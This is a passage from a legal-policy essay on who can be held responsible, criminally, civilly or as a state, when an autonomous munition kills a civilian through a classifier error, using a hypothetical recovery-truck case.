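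A recklessness rule can also give commanders a reason not to read warnings. A commander who reads that nobody has tested the munition on farmland risks prosecution if she launches it there, while one who leaves the warning unread may be only negligent. Armies can counter this by making it a disciplinary offence not to read the warning.

### The operator who does nothing

The operator in the truck case failed to stop an attack rather than launching one. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, describes a similar case in which a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks goes after a bus full of civilians, and asks whether failing to stop it is a war crime.

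It is unclear when a person can be held criminally responsible for failing to act. SIPRI reports that the states negotiating the Rome Statute dropped a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on its terms. Additional Protocol I requires states to act against grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that lawyers usually accept that a person can commit a crime by omission only if its definition includes a result, such as a death. Of the two treaties, only the protocol includes a result in its definition of the crime.

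None of this affects the operator as described, because he believed the label. But suppose he had seen the crane, understood that the vehicle was a civilian truck, and done nothing. Most people would say that he had killed the driver. He could probably be guilty under the protocol, but at the ICC his lawyer could argue that he had not directed an attack at anyone. A prosecutor would reply that an operator of this system approves an attack by letting the ten seconds run out. The prosecutor has the better argument, but it would be safer for states to write that rule into their own criminal codes than to wait for a test case. Bo expects omissions to become the main issue as operators supervise weapons instead of firing them.

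Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under either treaty, though SIPRI notes that a court might treat it as evidence of intent. Under national law, some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat careless conduct as a disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could apply to some cases. Soldiers are immune from ordinary criminal law only for violence that complies with the law of war.

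The commander in the truck case could therefore face a reprimand, or perhaps a charge of neglecting her duties, though neither would likely close Danaher's retribution gap.

### Is a weapon a subordinate?

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that other people commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for the crimes of forces under her effective control if:

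1. she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing such crimes or were about to; and
2. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The words "should have known" have made this rule attractive to people who want to close the responsibility gap. If the munition counted as one of her forces, a prosecutor would not need to prove that she intended anything.

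Spadaro argues that an autonomous weapon cannot count as a subordinate. Effective control means being able to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes, and ICC judges have looked for signs such as the power to issue orders, promote and discipline people, and start investigations. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, two legal scholars who disagree with Spadaro, point out that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, redirect it or limit its area. But she can do that with any weapon, including a howitzer, which nobody regards as a subordinate, and she cannot discipline an autonomous weapon or send it to a court.

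There must also be a crime for the commander to answer for. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough that the machine does something the law forbids, such as attacking civilians, even though it has no guilty mind. They compare the machine to a soldier who commits an unlawful act but has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptions for particular people in particular circumstances, whereas no machine can form the intention that the crime requires.

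Spadaro's position is more convincing. Under the alternative, a court could convict a commander of a war crime over a machine's error that she should have foreseen. That would treat negligence as a much graver offence and conflict with the principle that nobody should be punished without guilt.

The operator is a real subordinate, but his honest mistake was not a crime, so he is not criminally liable and his commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

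Her own decision to launch is judged separately. If she had meant the munitions to hit farmers, she would be guilty as the attacker, without relying on Article 28. If she had ordered an operator to attack them, she could be guilty of giving the order. Even if she did neither, she still had a duty to take precautions, and the state could be responsible if she breached it.

Spadaro thinks superior responsibility becomes more useful after a first mistake. Once the commander learns that the munition has confused a recovery truck with a tank, both she and her operators are on notice. If an operator then uses the same munition in a way that amounts to a war crime, the commander may be responsible for failing to prevent it. She might also have to ground the system until engineers have corrected it. But if she hides the first mistake from the next operator, he may be as innocent as the first operator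 was. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the commander herself had the state of mind that the crime requires.

### Prosecuting the engineers

The engineers in the truck case were probably at home when the munition dived. Bo argues in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that such distance does not rule out criminal responsibility. In Bo's view, responsibility depends on whether a programmer could understand and foresee the risk that led to the harm, and whether dealing with that risk was part of their job. The engineers who chose the desert images arguably meet both conditions, since they knew of the weakness and choosing suitable training data was their job.

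This would help a prosecutor show that they caused the death in the legal sense, but it would not make them war criminals. They did not intend to attack civilians, and their conduct must also be connected with an armed conflict. SIPRI notes that this connection could be hard to prove if they finished their work before the war began. It would be easier to prove for an engineer who updated the software during the fighting.

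A prosecutor might instead accuse the engineers of helping somebody else commit a crime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can be guilty of providing the means for a crime, but only if she does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who knows that an army uses her software to kill civilians, but cares only about her salary, might not have that purpose. Commentators disagree about how strictly to read the phrase. In the truck case, the charge would fail whatever the engineers' purpose, because nobody committed a war crime for them to assist.

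Bo cites a suggestion by the lawyer Paola Gaeta that the duty to carry out weapons reviews could be read as binding the individuals involved, such as testers, who might then face criminal responsibility for a serious failure. No treaty sets this out explicitly.

Ordinary criminal law, such as the law on negligent killing, does not require a link to a war. Its use in cases involving automated vehicles suggests that prosecutors pursue the user first. In March 2018 a car that Uber was using to test automated driving killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was allegedly streaming television on a phone. Federal investigators faulted both the driver and Uber, but Bo recounts that prosecutors charged the driver and dropped their investigation of the company. One case proves little, and the driver's alleged conduct was unusually bad, but the outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple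 zone.

### Suing the company

A civil claim does not require criminal intent. The driver's family could argue that the company was negligent, or that it sold a defective product with an inadequate warning. If the classifier had been part of a tractor, the claim would be promising, because the company knew of the weakness, could have tested for it, and mentioned it only indirectly in an annex.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Volvo and other large companies intended to accept strict liability for their self-driving cars, meaning they would pay for accidental harm even if they had not been careless. It adds that the prospect of strict liability and class actions gives manufacturers a reason to make their cars safe. Weapons makers face much less of this pressure.

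In the United States, a Supreme Court decision protects many of them. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued the manufacturer after his son survived a crash into the sea but drowned inside the aircraft. The escape hatch opened outwards, and he argued that the water had held it shut. By five votes to four, the court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a defective design if:

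1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government must be free to choose its own military designs, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices.

This defence suits a helicopter hatch better than a neural network. If an American army had asked only for software that "recognises armoured vehicles", the company would have chosen the desert images itself, and the government would not have approved a precise specification of the feature that failed. The company would have a stronger defence if officials had examined and accepted the mix of images. The third condition encourages a contractor to pass on what it knows, but not to find out more. The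 company in the truck case had never measured its software's error rate on farmland, so it had none to disclose.

The family would face another obstacle even if the company lost that argument. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and the makers of the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. The statute that allows people to sue the American government excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and the court held that the policy behind that exclusion also protected the manufacturers.

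Other countries have their own rules, so the family's prospects would depend partly on where the company was based. An army could also require in its contracts that a supplier contribute to any compensation the army pays. This would give the supplier a financial reason to test without requiring each family to win a lawsuit.

### Why a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

A state breaks international law when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on whose conduct counts as the state's. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army, is the conduct of the state. Nayak and colleagues note that this applies whether a human or a machine carried out the act.

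A private company's conduct does not usually count as the state's, but it does if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have set a demanding test for control. This hardly matters in the truck case, because the army bought the munition, accepted the trials and launched the attack. SIPRI adds that a state is responsible for its own failure to carry out a proper weapons review, whoever built the weapon.

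State responsibility also suits cases where knowledge is spread across several people or offices. A criminal court must find one person with both the required conduct and state of mind. In the truck case, the defence ministry kept the relevant papers in three different offices, but this makes no difference to a claim against the state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI makes it difficult to hold individuals responsible, and therefore turns to state responsibility.

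The hard part is proving that the state breached an obligation. The United States told the UN expert group that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland has argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even when a malfunction is the cause. Some lawyers would take a middle position and ask whether the people involved did what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available.

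The truck case may not depend on this disagreement. The state had a duty to take all feasible precautions, and it would have been feasible to send the commander a trial report or to put one recovery truck on the range. A lawyer could argue that the state breached this duty without claiming that every malfunction is a breach. The disagreement matters more when an army tests thoroughly and still kills someone through a very rare error. The army has probably broken no rule on the American view, but it might still owe reparation on the Swiss view.

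Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The United States has not joined the protocol, but a nearly identical rule in a Hague convention of 1907 binds it. Reparation can also include an acknowledgement or an apology, which may matter as much to the driver's family as the money.

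But the family usually cannot claim it themselves. National courts generally refuse to hear cases against a foreign state for what its armed forces did in a war, and international claims mostly belong to states, so the family's own government has to be willing to press the claim. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons undermine victims' right to a remedy because it is unclear who the perpetrator is. A claim against a state avoids much of that problem because it only requires establishing whose munition it was.

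States sometimes compensate victims without accepting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, while denying legal liability. Such payments can reach people faster than a judgment would, but the state decides whether to offer anything and how much.

### Paying without proof of fault

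In *War Torts*, a 2016 article, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a more reliable arrangement, in which states would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, without proof that any person was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anybody acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a war crime.

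Such a rule has precedents. Besides the national laws on explosives, a 1972 treaty makes a state that launches an object into space pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was careful. Under a similar rule for weapons, the driver's family would have to show only that the army's munition had killed a civilian, and would not need the annex or the trial report. The army would also have a reason to test munitions before buying them, because it would pay for their errors.

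The main practical objection is that states would have to agree to this, and those planning to use the most autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most. A rich army might also treat compensation as a running cost. That is a fair worry, though armies now often pay nothing for a wrongful strike. Others fear that payments would replace prosecutions. Crootof meant war torts to supplement criminal law, but a government that had paid might well feel it had done enough.

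If a state is liable only for a "serious violation", it can still argue that an honest accident violated nothing, which would reopen the dispute between the United States and Switzerland. A rule of liability without fault would have to apply whenever an autonomous weapon struck a civilian who was not a lawful target.

It would also treat victims unequally. The truck driver's family would receive compensation, while a neighbour widowed by a stray artillery shell might get nothing. This could give armies a reason to prefer artillery. In 2022 Crootof proposed a broader scheme that would cover civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war, whatever the weapon. Bo quotes the article's opening claim that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". The broader scheme is fairer to victims, but it would cost states far more, so they are less likely to accept it.

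### Does the law have a gap?

Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*, that neither the users nor the makers of an autonomous weapon would usually be liable for its unlawful acts. It has continued to press for remedies. Its 2026 statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, issued shortly before the UN group adopted its elements, urged states to keep the provisions on traceable, explainable systems and on accountability.

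The British government has told the United Nations that "there is no gap in the application of IHL in respect to autonomy". The training tool for British defence projects quotes this statement in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, which also contains the comparison with a dog left with a neighbour. The tool's argument is that somebody is always accountable for the dog, so there are "no circumstances in which there is an issue with accountability".

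Britain and Human Rights Watch are partly discussing different things. Britain is right that humanitarian law applies to every autonomous weapon and every stage of its use, but Human Rights Watch is asking whether anyone would be liable after a wrongful death. In the truck case, the law applied throughout, yet a war crimes court would probably convict nobody.

The comparison with dogs supports Crootof's proposal to make states pay without proof of fault, but it does not describe the current law on war crimes. In many countries an owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before, but the owner of a dog that unexpectedly kills a visitor is not usually guilty of murder.

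The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies differently, in an argument that Bo sets out and disputes. He points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle while honestly believing it to be an enemy tank commits no war crime either. He argues that autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave more wrongful deaths unpunished than human soldiers do, and that more accurate machines might leave fewer.

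This seems correct as an account of criminal law. A pilot who had looked at the same blurred picture and bombed the truck would have had the same defence as the operator.

Bo replies that human and machine errors are hard to count separately because people and software now make targeting errors together, and that armies have published few statistics on human errors anyway. Bo also argues that nobody should treat the existing lack of accountability as inevitable. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a mistaken strike can blame somebody else's information. The truck case follows the same pattern, except that the people involved can also blame an annex and a classifier.

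As with Smith's comparison, the number of attacks matters too. If a machine makes half as many errors per attack as a person, but the army carries out five times as many attacks because the machine is cheap and quick, there will be two and a half times as many wrongful strikes.

### Finding out what happened

All these routes depend on evidence. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to trial, and to suppress other violations. SIPRI finds no universal guidelines for doing this. States choose their own methods and rarely publish much about them.

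An investigation usually begins with a harmful event and only later considers whether anyone committed a crime or the state broke a rule, though in the truck case it might never begin. Many armies assess the damage after every strike, but if the assessment relies on the label the munition gave its target, the file may record one armoured vehicle destroyed. When the family reports a missing recovery truck, their report will seem to conflict with the file. The US military sorts such reports into "credible" and "non-credible" before it investigates. Critics cited by SIPRI say that internal inquiries often favour military sources over civilian ones.

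The kind of inquiry also affects which failings are examined. A criminal investigation might end quickly once it was clear that the operator had believed the label. Several countries use administrative inquiries to establish the facts of an incident, and these can examine failings that are not crimes, which include most of the failings in this case. Some states also run safety investigations into technical faults. Critics complain that armies tend to investigate each incident separately, so an inquiry into a strike on one truck may never reveal that the same munition has hit others.

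Investigators may not be able to explain why a neural network chose a particular label, and SIPRI warns that this could prevent them from gathering important evidence. The obstacle is smaller if the company has kept the exact version of the software and the munition has transmitted its last pictures. Investigators could then run the classifier again on those pictures, and on pictures of other recovery trucks in green fields, and count the mistakes. The results would not explain how the network reached its answer, but they would show whether a simple test could have revealed the danger beforehand, which matters more to a court deciding whether somebody was negligent. If the software had gone on learning after the attack, the version that made the mistake might no longer exist.

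Records of what people knew are just as important. A prosecutor who suspected the commander of recklessness would need to know which warnings the commander had received before the launch. A family suing the company would need the specification that the government had approved. A government claiming reparation would need the trial report, or at least proof that the trials had left out recovery trucks. Portugal has told the UN expert group that every use of force should be traceable to the human operating the machine, but in the truck case, tracing it that way would identify only the operator.

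Outsiders find it hardest to get these records. International investigators generally depend on states to share them voluntarily, unless the UN Security Council has made cooperation compulsory. A state that wanted to appear helpful could hand over only the recording of the operator's screen. Investigators would have to know the other documents existed before they could ask for them.
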